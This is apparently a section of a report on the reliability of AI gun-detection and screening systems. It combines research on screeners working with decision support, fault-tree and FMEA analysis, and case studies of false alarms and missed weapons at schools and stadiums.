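Real weapons are rarer than the targets in laboratory studies, but data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage come closer to that rarity. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the study behind those figures, found that detection fell by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency. The guards in the earlier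 stadium example find a weapon in roughly one of 480 searches, or 0.2%. Searching a bag by hand differs from playing a phone game, so the 27% doesn't carry over, but it would be surprising if rarity had no effect on guards.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious the problem is. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses disappeared when observers could correct a response they had just given. Some misses, then, happen because people respond "nothing there" out of habit. A button that recalls the last bag is a simple way to correct those errors, but it doesn't help a screener who never noticed the knife.

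Other remedies have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe's group tried in earlier work. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, raised the detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms. Having two people search together did not help in that work, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory mammogram task in which a second reader reduced misses.

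Human review also becomes less reliable over long shifts. CASRA's *Publication on remote versus local cabin baggage screening* (2024) summarises an experiment in which screeners who worked away from the lane found more prohibited items than those beside it, but took longer. Detection declined with time in both groups, and faster under a heavy workload.

People's tendency to miss rare threats is also a good reason to use software. In a simulation of guards watching several camera feeds, participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). No school could hire enough people to watch thousands of camera feeds more reliably than that.

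### Screeners who work with software

Much of the best evidence on people and detectors working together comes from airports. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an experiment with 100 professional screeners. Each had 15 seconds to clear or reject each of 384 X-ray images, 48 of which showed a bomb, gun or knife hidden inside an electronic device. One group worked unaided, while two others saw red frames imitating the alarms of an explosives detector. The frames marked 12 of the 16 bombs and about 9% of the other images. One of the aided groups saw the devices in separate trays, and the other saw them inside packed bags.

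| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that screeners upheld (r) | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms that screeners upheld (s) | 13% | 8% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners found | 40% | 18% |
| Bombs found by screener and software together (calculated from the rows above) | about 54% | about 39% |
| Bombs flagged by the software | 75% | 75% |

The screeners cleared about nine in ten false alarms, as venues want reviewers to do, but they also cleared around half of the real bombs that the software had flagged. With the devices in trays, they still found more bombs than the unaided group. In both arrangements, however, an operator who opened every flagged bag would have done better.

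Dismissing true alarms after many false ones is known as alarm fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect. Huegli (2021), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, links readiness to act on alarms to their precision, the share that are real. In the 2022 experiment, 12 of the 46 alarms were real, a precision of 26%, and the screeners knew the detector's error rates beforehand. At the stadium, precision was 0.2%. Overreliance is the opposite error, in which the screener assumes a bag is safe because the software did not flag it. Screeners missed 82% of the unflagged bombs inside bags, partly because the bombs were hard to see and partly, the researchers argue, because they relied on the software. Asking staff whether they trust the detector would not have revealed either problem, since answers to a trust questionnaire showed no significant relation to what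 the screeners did.

Human reviewers appeared to do much better in a later experiment. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. The simulated software again flagged 75% of bombs, but screener and software together found 90 to 93%. Even if the screeners upheld every true alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs the software missed.

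The two results are compatible. In the 2022 experiment, the bombs were inside electronics, which hid the wires and detonators that screeners learn to recognise. In the 2025 experiment, they were in ordinary bags and appeared in 12% of images instead of 4%, and 60% of the alarms were real. The difficulty of the images probably explains much of the gap, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say how much. Performance could be worse at a real checkpoint, where bombs are rarer, according to the 2025 paper. Certifiers therefore cannot assume that r and s measured for one kind of weapon at one base rate apply to other weapons or base rates.

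### Alarm-only viewing

Airports are moving towards showing screeners fewer images. *Beyond the Checkpoint*, from the Canadian screening authority CATSA, describes tests of an "image-on-alarm-only" mode, in which officers look only at flagged bags. According to Bielby (2026), software from Smiths Detection gained European approval in April 2026 for alarm-only use with one of the company's CT scanners. Pack (2026) reports that Italy's aviation authority followed in July.

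Screeners miss more weapons when weapons are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. This is a good reason to show them only the bags that the software flags. If one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon and the software has a 90% detection probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, about one flagged bag in 57 contains a weapon. Screeners then see far fewer images, and weapons are almost 18 times as common in those images as in the full set.

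What the airport gives up is the screener's chance to find what the software missed. Write u for the share of unflagged weapons that a screener would find. If screeners view every image and may clear alarms on screen, the system detects

D·r + (1 − D)·u.

If screeners see only flagged bags and must search each one by hand, the system detects a share D of the bombs, assuming the hand search always succeeds. With the 2022 figures for devices inside bags, the first arrangement finds 39% of bombs and the second 75%. In the 2025 experiment, the first found at least 90%, and the second would have found 75%. Showing screeners only flagged bags is therefore safer when they are poor at the task, but more dangerous when they are good at it.

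Whether screeners may clear a flagged bag after looking at its image matters just as much. If they may, alarm-only viewing detects only D·r, or about 35% with the 2022 figures. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every flagged bag to a secondary search and still having screeners look at the images. That detects D + (1 − D)·u, or about 80% with the 2022 figures, but it requires the most labour, which alarm-only viewing is meant to save.

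These percentages come from simulated explosives alarms, and newer software for detecting guns and knives may do better. There is little direct evidence of how this newer software affects screeners. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) announced an eye-tracking study of screeners with and without such software, with results to follow once the analysis was complete. Screeners who view every image sometimes find a weapon in an unflagged bag, and the airport learns something from each find about what the software misses. If screeners view only flagged images, the airport loses this information and has to rely on tests with known weapons.

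### Errors that software and reviewer share

Multiplying the software's error rate by the reviewer's gives the combined rate of false alerts only if their errors are independent, and they rarely are. The images that reach the reviewer are the ones the software scored as most likely to show guns, and many of them will look like guns to a person too. Suppose the software wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000 and a reviewer wrongly upholds one in 20. Multiplying these rates gives one false alert per 20,000 images, but if the reviewer upholds half of the images the software wrongly flags, the rate is one in 2,000, ten times higher. A test of reviewers therefore has to use the software's own false alarms, because a random sample of harmless pictures would be too easy.

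Similarly, people who miss a target often miss it again on a second look, because some targets are hard to see. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people saw the same displays twice. When a display held two dissimilar targets, people missed the same one both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

The alarm also changes where people look. In the 2025 experiment, the software searched only for explosives and marked each alarm with a red frame. In one group, all of its false alarms fell on bags that held a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. The miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher in the groups with such misplaced frames than among screeners whose false alarms all fell on harmless bags. One explanation is that people stop searching once they have dealt with the frame. There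 was no clear effect for guns, which are easier to recognise.

On 9 December 2025, a false alarm from ZeroEyes' software led to a lockdown at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The software flagged a student in camouflage who, according to the police report quoted by WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), was holding an object "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The company says that trained employees review alerts before sending them, but this one still went out. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) recounts that an officer was already searching classrooms when dispatchers told him that, on a closer look at the image, the rifle might be a band instrument. He found the student in the band room with a clarinet. The student was dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up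 day.

At Kenwood High School the reviewers cancelled the alert but the police came anyway, whereas in Oviedo the reviewers failed to catch the false alarm. Pose and clothing evidently made the picture convincing. ZeroEyes' co-founder Sam Alaimo told the Post that it strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad". Knowing about the dress-up day and the band room, and perhaps seeing the seconds of video before and after, would have settled the matter, but the picture showed none of this. A phone call to the school might have supplied the missing context, but the delay could lead to deaths if the gun were real.

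Alaimo denies that there was an error. "That was better to dispatch [police] than not dispatch," he said, and argued that school and police chiefs want an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". This may be a reasonable case for giving reviewers a low threshold, but the clarinet was still a false alarm. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union says that a person told by a computer that there is a gun, and that seconds count, will err on the side of calling it a weapon. This pressure pushes reviewers in the opposite direction from the low-prevalence effect, so their error rates depend heavily on which mistake their employer tells them to avoid. A certifier should ask for the reviewers' written instructions along with their test scores.

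### The guns at the Melbourne Cricket Ground

On 3 April 2025, two men allegedly carried guns into an Australian Rules football match attended by 82,058 people at the Melbourne Cricket Ground (MCG). The ground had installed Evolv gateways the year before. Information Age's *AI scanners not to blame for guns incident, says MCG* reports that police found the weapons only because the men had behaved badly and refused to leave.

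Accounts differ on what failed. The stadium's chief executive, Stuart Fox, said the gateways were not at fault. Dawn's *MCG to beef up security after two charged with guns* reports officials as saying that the screening units detected the guns but staff then failed to do a thorough follow-up search. Andrew Dillon, chief executive of the Australian Football League, gave the same account of the stadium's findings in a statement published by AFL (2025). The venue staff's union, MEAA (2025), instead complained of the security system's "failure to detect the weapon" and called for answers about Evolv's role.

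The evidence favours a failed hand search. The stadium had examined how the men got in and blamed its own security operation, while the union offered no evidence that the gateways had failed to alarm. But the league was relaying the stadium's conclusion, so the two statements count as one source, and the stadium had a reason to defend equipment it had recently bought. If the stadium's account is right, the detector raised its alarm and the armed men got in because r was less than 1, so the guns were not misses in the strict sense.

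The stadium responded by extending its manual searches, which addresses the reported failure if guards keep looking until they find what set off the alarm. Recording the object found after each alert would show whether they do. Publishing the entries for the two men from such a log could have settled the argument with the union.

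## Fault trees for missed weapons and for harm from false alarms

In Utica, the detector missed a knife. In Dallas in 2025, a classmate opened a side door. In Melbourne, if the stadium's account is right, guards responded to an alarm but failed to find the guns. A fault tree puts all these ways for a weapon to get inside on one diagram, with a probability for each, so an assessor can work out how much a better detector would help.

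### How a fault tree works

The analyst starts with one unwanted event, called the *top event*, and asks what could directly cause it. Each answer goes in a box underneath, and the analyst repeats the question for each box until only *basic events* remain, which are failures simple enough for their probability to be estimated directly. Gates connect the boxes. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate means all of them must happen.

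A *cut set* is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) gives an example in which the cut sets for event Y are {A, D}, {B, C}, {E, F} and {A}. Since A alone causes Y, D is unnecessary in {A, D}. The *minimal cut sets*, which contain no unnecessary events, are therefore {A}, {B, C} and {E, F}. A minimal cut set with one member, such as {A}, is a single point of failure.

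If the basic events are independent, so that one happening does not change the chance of another, the probabilities combine as follows:

AND: P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The OR formula is one minus the probability that none of the events happens. If every basic event in the example has a probability of 0.1, Y has a probability of about 0.118. Halving the probability of A lowers that to 0.069, whereas eliminating all the other events lowers it only to 0.1.

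### Tree one: an armed person enters

In this tree, the probability of the top event is the share of armed people trying to enter who get in. All the numbers are assumed.

```
An armed person enters
└─ OR
   ├─ bypasses the screened entrance (0.02)
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ someone opens a side door (0.10)
   │     └─ nobody at that door stops the person (0.20)
   ├─ detector misses the weapon (0.10)
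   └─ search after an alarm fails to find it (0.05)
```

The venue keeps the person out only if all three defences work, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.84, so the probability that an armed person enters is about 0.16. The table shows what happens when the venue improves one or more of the defences.

| Improvement | Probability that an armed person enters |
|---|---|
| None | 0.162 |
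| Bypassing becomes ten times rarer | 0.147 |
| Failed searches become ten times rarer | 0.122 |
| Detector misses become ten times rarer | 0.078 |
| Detector never misses | 0.069 |
| Misses and failed searches both become ten times rarer | 0.035 |

Improving the detector is the best single step here, but cutting its miss probability from 0.10 to 0.01 only halves the overall risk, to about 0.08. After that, even a perfect detector would lower the risk only slightly further, and training the searchers would help more.

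The figure for bypassing is the weakest of the three because it depends on what an attacker chooses to do. Nigam and colleagues warn that calculations based on fault probabilities stop making sense once attacks are included. Attack trees, which lay out an attacker's options in a similar format, are better suited to analyzing those choices. By counting only armed people who try to enter, the analyst avoids guessing how often attacks happen, but still has to guess how many attackers would look for a side door.

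The fault tree for camera software needs another basic event, because the gun may never come into view. Suppose half of all guns never do, the software misses 10% of the visible ones, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 5% of true alerts. The chance that no alert gets through is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.57. Software that recognised every visible gun would lower that chance only to about 0.53.

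This event is central to a dispute over the shooting at Antioch High School. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a survivor has sued Omnilert, alleging that it knew or should have known its product had significant limitations. Omnilert maintains that the gun was not visible to the cameras. One of the plaintiff's lawyers objected to a product that works only under such specific conditions.

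### Tree two: armed police confront an unarmed person

The second tree is based on the incident at Kenwood High School in October 2025.

```
Armed police confront an unarmed person
└─ AND
   ├─ software flags a harmless object
   ├─ vendor's staff uphold the flag
   └─ police act on the alert
      └─ OR
         ├─ district reviewers wrongly confirm it
         └─ police act although reviewers cancelled it
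            └─ AND
               ├─ a recipient passes the alert on anyway
               └─ nobody stops the response in time
```

A false alert can send police to an unarmed person by two paths. On the confirmation path, the district's reviewers wrongly confirm the alert. The clarinet alert in Oviedo resembled this path, since the vendor's reviewers upheld it. On the cancellation path, the district's reviewers correctly cancel the alert but somebody acts on it anyway, as happened at Kenwood.

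| Time | What happened | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| By 7:04 p.m. | The software flagged Taki Allen's image; Omnilert's staff upheld it and sent the alert | Both events that make up a false alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Three reviewers cancelled the alert | The confirmation path closed |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the precinct | A recipient passed the alert on |
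| 7:21 | Dispatchers sent officers, according to the students' lawsuit | Nobody stopped the response |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived | The top event followed |

The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports the review by the vendor's own staff and quotes a company spokesperson as saying the image "closely resembled a gun being held". The order of the cancellation and the search matters for the fault tree. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the search, but the official timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools puts it before.

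In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the superintendent said that humans have to verify an alert before police respond. That safer arrangement would be an AND gate, since police would respond only if an alert was confirmed. In practice, anyone who received the alert could call the police, which created a second path to a police response.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the Kenwood alert after several complaints. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the county police. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to the inspector general's report, zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the text saying reviewers had cancelled the alert. The principal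 described trying to contact safety staff, and noticing the cancellation only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

The inspector general also found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. He recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so everyone sees alerts in the same format, and training staff and police twice a year. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but investigators couldn't verify this because they received no attendance logs. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, says the report found that the principal had received no training in Omnilert.

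Accounts of what triggered the alert conflict. The inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held an "unidentified item" that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert's spokesperson had blamed the lighting, the colours on the crisp bag and the way Allen held it. Allen, who saw the picture, said it looked like a bag of crisps. If the pose alone can trigger an alert, the basic event will happen more often, because students hold phones near their pockets all day. Showing the software the same pose with the bag, with a phone and with an empty hand would help to settle the question.

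The inspector general found no racial bias and said the software considers objects rather than race or gender. Allen's grandfather rejects that finding and doubts that the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white. The principal's decision is a separate event in the fault tree, so evidence about the software cannot settle whether race influenced it.

### What the lawsuit alleges

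On 17 November 2026, Allen and three other students sued the school board, the county, Omnilert, school officials and police officers. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the complaint alleges that the alert had a 90% confidence rating and that the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved an alert. It also alleges that the principal sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the police, and that at least six patrol cars arrived. No court has ruled on these allegations.

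The students' lawyer says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal "overrides the cancellation". According to the inspector general, she did not notice it. A clearer notice would prevent an oversight but would do little to stop someone who had seen the cancellation and disagreed with it. To prevent a deliberate override, the district would need a rule about who may call the police based on an alert, with an exception for staff who see a gun themselves.

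According to the suit, the incident could have been much worse. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that an officer told the students, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." In a fault tree with "police shoot an unarmed person" as the top event, the Kenwood incident would be one level below, joined by an AND gate to a sudden movement that officers misread.

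News reports differ on the inspector general's figures for false alerts. The Banner says that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts required staff to notify police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* says that, according to the lawsuit, the inspector general found over 99% false positives. These figures are not quite equivalent, because an alert on a police officer's gun would be correct but would not require a call to the police.

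### How many confrontations to expect

Let N be the number of false alerts that reach the district each year, c the share that reviewers wrongly confirm, and a the share of cancelled alerts that police act on anyway. If every wrongly confirmed alert leads to a confrontation, the expected number per year is

N · [c + (1 − c) · a].

If there are 900 false alerts a year, c is 0.5% and a is 0.1%, about 5.4 confrontations a year result, 4.5 from wrong confirmations and 0.9 from cancelled alerts. If reviewers become ten times better at rejecting false alerts, the total falls to about 1.35. Two thirds of the remaining confrontations come from cancelled alerts, and better reviewing cannot prevent those.

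The probability of the cancellation path rises with the number of recipients. If each of 15 recipients has an independent 1 in 15,000 chance of setting off a police response to a cancelled alert, the OR formula gives the assumed 0.1%. Cutting the list to five people would reduce this to about 0.03%, but could also delay the warning about a real gun.

These inputs illustrate the method and may be far from the true figures for Baltimore County. The students' lawyer claims the county has 12 false positives a day, which would be about 4,400 a year if the system ran every day. The Banner's account gives only "thousands" of alerts since 2023. If Kenwood were the only confrontation in 5,000 false alerts, the rate would be 0.02%, a thirtieth of the 0.6% the assumed inputs imply.

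Counting also requires a precisely defined top event. The AI Incident Database lists a 2025 case in which an AI system reported a possible gun at Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, and police responded but found no threat. An analyst has to decide beforehand whether a police search of a building counts as a confrontation.

### When the basic event is a classifier error

A cable can break at an unpredictable moment, so engineers assign it a failure rate. A trained classifier that does not learn in service gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, therefore treats its errors as insufficient performance rather than random breakdowns. The probability of an error comes from the images the classifier happens to receive:

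P(error) = the sum of P(x) over every image x that the classifier gets wrong.

Standard aviation practice assigns probabilities in a fault tree only to hardware failures. Pai's definition justifies assigning one to classifier errors too, but that probability holds only while the mix of images stays the same.

Weapons detectors have the same limitation. Suppose 80% of the armed people in tree one carry handguns, which the detector misses 2% of the time, and 20% carry large knives, which it misses 42% of the time. The 42% comes from the 24 walk-throughs described earlier, and the other figures are assumed. The average miss probability is still 0.10, but the chance of getting in is about 0.09 with a handgun and 0.46 with a knife. If knives became half of the weapons, the overall figure would rise from 0.16 to 0.27 with the same detector. An assessor should therefore calculate the tree separately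 for each kind of weapon and for any condition that makes a large difference.

### Deriving the requirement from the target

Pai also uses a fault tree in the opposite direction, starting with an acceptable failure probability for the whole system and deriving a limit for the classifier. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. In the safety assessment, the target for such failures means that the sign detector may miss a sign in at most 0.02% of taxi operations (one in 5,000).

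The detector examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six of them. It fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in each image and the misses are independent,

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. This equals 0.02% when p is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, so a classifier that misses the sign in one image out of ten could still satisfy a demanding system target.

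That result assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but in video they are not. Glare that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. If all 12 images succeeded or failed together, the system would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the target. Pai accepts that the frames are correlated but argues that independence is a reasonable assumption for setting requirements if testers verify them on realistic, correlated sequences. This defence holds only if the testers check the system's overall miss rate against its target, because a classifier could meet the 10% limit for single images while the system still missed far too many signs. A certifier of gun-detection cameras should likewise ask for the share of guns missed as people carry them past the camera, rather than the share missed in individual frames.

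The same reasoning gives a limit for the gateway in tree one. If T is the largest acceptable probability that an armed person enters, b the probability of bypassing the entrance and s the probability of a failed search, the detector's miss probability must be no more than

1 − (1 − T) / ((1 − b)(1 − s)).

With the assumed values for b and s, the detector may miss at most 3.3% of weapons under a target of 0.10. Under a target of 0.05, the allowed miss rate is negative, so no detector could meet the target until the venue improved its side doors or searches.

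Pai's requirements cover only misses, and the paper acknowledges that leaving out false positives makes them too optimistic. Tree two can supply a limit on false alerts. At the assumed error rates, a district that accepts one confrontation a year can allow about 167 false alerts a year. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras in Baltimore County's schools, so each camera could produce one false alert about every 57 years. If reviewers wrongly confirmed a tenth as many alerts, the limit would rise to about 667 false alerts a year.

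### Why a second detector helps less than expected

A venue might try to reduce misses by adding a second detector and searching anyone who sets off either one. If each detector misses 10% of weapons and their errors are independent, only 1% of weapons will get past both. But two detectors can fail for the same reason, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Both may be poor at detecting the same type of knife, or depend on the same power supply.

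In the earlier mix of handguns and knives, both detectors will miss 0.42 × 0.42, or about 18%, of the knives, even if their errors are independent for each kind of weapon. Over the whole mix, both will miss 3.6% of weapons, more than three times the result of multiplying their average miss rates.

| Arrangement | Weapons missed by every detector | Probability that an armed person enters |
|---|---|---|
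| One detector | 10% | 0.162 |
| Two detectors, fully independent errors | 1% | 0.078 |
| Two detectors, both weak on knives | 3.6% | 0.102 |
| Two detectors that always miss the same weapons | 10% | 0.162 |

Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. If p is the probability that one detector fails and β the share of its failures that come from causes affecting both, the probability that both fail is roughly

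βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 10% and β at 30%, the result is 3.5%, most of it from the shared causes. Adding a third identical detector would hardly reduce it. A different kind of sensor would help more, if it can detect the weapons that the existing one misses. Nigam and colleagues describe a similar design for airbags, which can combine signals from a crash sensor and a gyroscope to avoid opening by mistake. But if the same tired guard searches everyone either detector flags, failed searches remain a shared cause of missed weapons.

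The second detector also adds false alarms. If each detector has a false-alarm rate of 4.3% and their errors are independent, searching everyone who sets off either one raises the rate to 8.4%. Searching only people who set off both would cut the rate to about 0.2%, but would raise the miss rate from 10% to 19%.

Human checks can also fail from a shared cause. At Kenwood, the school's police officer, the precinct and the patrol officers each had a chance to stop the response, but according to the lawsuit they were all acting on an alert from the principal. The students' lawyers say the responding officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. Ten people in the police department had also received the original notification, and the complaint says everyone who received it was automatically sent a cancellation notice. A dispatcher who checked the alert's status before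 sending a car would have had a source of information independent of the principal.

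## Failure mode and effects analysis of a detection system

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's parts. The analyst lists them, asks how each could fail, and follows each failure forward to the people it could hurt. This can catch failures that a fault tree leaves out, because a fault tree starts from a harm and includes only the failures that the analyst connects with it. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) traces FMEA to a 1949 US military standard. Ford introduced it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals now use it too.

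### From a list of parts to a list of actions

The car industry's current method has seven steps, which PTC, an engineering software company, lists on a help page. A school that runs gun-detection software on its cameras could apply them like this:

1. Plan the work and choose a team. Besides the vendor's engineers, it needs a guard, someone from the school office and someone from the police control room.
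2. Break the system into parts, such as cameras, network, software, threshold, reviewers, contact list and the phones that receive alerts.
3. Write down what each part has to do. The cameras have to show the software every place where somebody might hold a gun.
4. Work out how each part could fail, what could cause the failure and what would follow from it.
5. Record the existing controls and rate the risk.
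6. Choose improvements, then rate the risk again as it would be with those in place.
7. Document the results.

A *failure mode* is a way a part can fail. Nigam and colleagues give four examples: a function stops completely, works only partly, behaves wrongly, or acts when it should not. In a camera system, these could be a crashed server, one dead camera, an alert that gives the wrong room, and an alert when nobody has a gun.

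A vendor can carry out an FMEA of the product's design, but only the venue can analyse its own guards, queues and telephone calls. Barsalou advises teams to adapt the ratings from older analyses instead of copying them. For example, a rating from a school where two people receive alerts is of little use at a school where 15 do.

### The ratings and what they hide

The team gives each failure three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity runs from 1 for an effect nobody notices to 10 for one that endangers people without warning. Occurrence is how often the cause arises. Detection is how hard the failure is to notice, so 10 means staff would almost certainly overlook it. The detection rating is separate from a weapons detector's detection probability, where a high number is good.

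Multiplying the three ratings gives the *risk priority number* (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000. Teams traditionally deal with the highest numbers first.

The RPN can give very different failures the same priority. If a gateway loses power while people are walking through, someone could bring in a gun, but this rarely happens and guards usually notice, so the team rates it 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. Another gateway sometimes draws its red box slightly off target, which makes searches take longer, and the team rates that 3 × 4 × 5 = 60. There are 24 combinations of ratings that produce an RPN of 60. The ratings are also only ranks, but multiplying them treats a failure with an occurrence rating of 4 as twice as frequent as one rated 2, which may not be true.

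According to Barsalou, some organisations multiply only severity and occurrence. This gives the two gateway failures different scores, 20 and 12, but doesn't account for whether anyone would notice them.

The 2019 joint handbook of the American and German car industry associations replaces the multiplication with a table that converts the three ratings into an *action priority* of high, medium or low. The table puts most weight on severity, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou compares a failure rated 10, 6 and 2 with one rated 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120, but the action priority is high for the first, which threatens lives, and low for the second, which customers would barely notice. When the priority is high, the team must improve the design or write down a strong justification for leaving it alone. The engineering standards body SAE International (2021) introduced the same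 method in its FMEA standard, J1739.

Severe failures do not always get a high priority. A failure with a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 1 gets a low priority whatever its detection rating. The tables also don't necessarily create more work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and found that acting on every high and medium priority required about as many actions as acting on every RPN of 100 or more, though not always for the same failures.

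### A worked example for a school

The next two tables analyse a hypothetical school with gateways at the entrance and gun-detection software on its cameras. The first describes the failures.

| Failure | Possible cause | Effect | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun outside the cameras' view | Software runs on only some cameras, or a camera points elsewhere | No alert | Vendor tests each camera at installation |
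| Gateway flags a harmless object | A laptop or binder resembles a weapon to the sensor | Needless search | Guard opens the bag |
| Camera software flags a harmless object | Its shape or the person's pose resembles a gun | Armed police may confront an unarmed person | Reviewers check the image |
| Electrical interference | Nearby equipment disturbs the gateway's signal | More misses or more false alarms | Vendor surveys the site once |
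| Wrong threshold | Staff change the setting to shorten the queue | More misses | Manager approves changes |
| Crowding at the entrance | More alarms than guards can check | People wait unprotected; guards rush or wave people through | Guard watches the queue |
| Regression after a software update | New version handles one kind of weapon worse | More misses of that weapon | Vendor tests the new version |
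| Alert sent to the wrong person | Contact list is out of date or too long | A real alert goes unread, or police respond to a false one | Office checks the list once a year |

The second gives ratings for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), all invented, along with a possible action.

| Failure | S | O | D | RPN | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun outside the cameras' view | 10 | 6 | 8 | 480 | Map what every camera covers; walk the building with a dummy gun |
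| Wrong threshold | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 | Lock the setting and log every change |
| Camera software flags a harmless object | 9 | 6 | 5 | 270 | Call police only after a confirmed review |
| Alert sent to the wrong person | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 | Shorten the list; hold a monthly drill |
| Regression after a software update | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 | Repeat tests for each kind of weapon |
| Electrical interference | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 | Send test objects through every morning |
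| Crowding at the entrance | 9 | 7 | 2 | 126 | Add guards or stagger arrival times |
| Gateway flags a harmless object | 3 | 9 | 2 | 54 | Tell students which items to take out |

If the school acted only on failures with an RPN above 150, it would ignore crowding, which scores lower mainly because a queue is easy to see. Barsalou advises against such cut-offs, though some customers in the car industry insist on them. Crowding is a high priority in the action-priority table, but so is every other failure rated 9 or 10 for severity. A school with seven high priorities still has to decide where to start, so action priorities are less helpful where almost any failure could contribute to a death.

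The order also depends on the team's judgement. Rating the misdirected alert 5 instead of 7 for detection would lower its RPN from 252 to 180 and put it below electrical interference.

### The gun at Antioch High School

The first failure occurred at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025. Omnilert's software was running when a student began shooting in the cafeteria, but it raised no alarm. The student fired ten shots in 17 seconds, according to Undark.

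WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting* reports Omnilert's explanation. The district or school had chosen to run the software on about a quarter of the building's cameras. One of these was in the cafeteria, but it pointed at a different part of the room. Omnilert believes the gunman kept the pistol hidden until the shooting. The same camera later raised alerts on police officers' guns, which the company cites as proof that the system worked.

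District officials said instead that the gunman was too far from the cameras, as Musa reported for CNN. In that case, the gun may have filled too few pixels, and the school would have needed closer or sharper cameras. Omnilert's account implies that the school needed to cover more of the room. That account is more detailed, and the later alerts support Omnilert's claim that the software was working, but they don't establish that it would have recognised a pistol at the gunman's distance. Both parties had an interest in their versions, since a wounded student is suing Omnilert and the district had decided where to use the software.

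Omnilert now recommends running the software on all eligible cameras. In an FMEA, this would lower the occurrence rating but leave severity almost unchanged. Suppliers of such systems claim an alert can reach the police within five seconds, but at Antioch that would still have left 12 seconds of shooting. Stopping a hidden gun requires a different kind of sensor. Nashville's schools have since put Omnilert's software on more cameras and added Evolv's system in all middle and high schools.

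### Binders and bottles at Hempfield

In December 2025, Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania began installing Wi-AI, an experimental detector that uses Wi-Fi signals to look for concealed weapons. The developer's chief executive, Skip Smith, claimed in CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security* that it had 95% accuracy and a false-positive rate of about 4% "in our testing so far". If he meant that the detector flags 4% of harmless people, a school with 2,000 students would get about 80 false alarms each morning.

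The school planned to introduce the system at its main entrance in late September 2026 but put it on hold because it gave false alarms on binders and water bottles, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system*. The school still uses its OPENGATE walk-through detectors.

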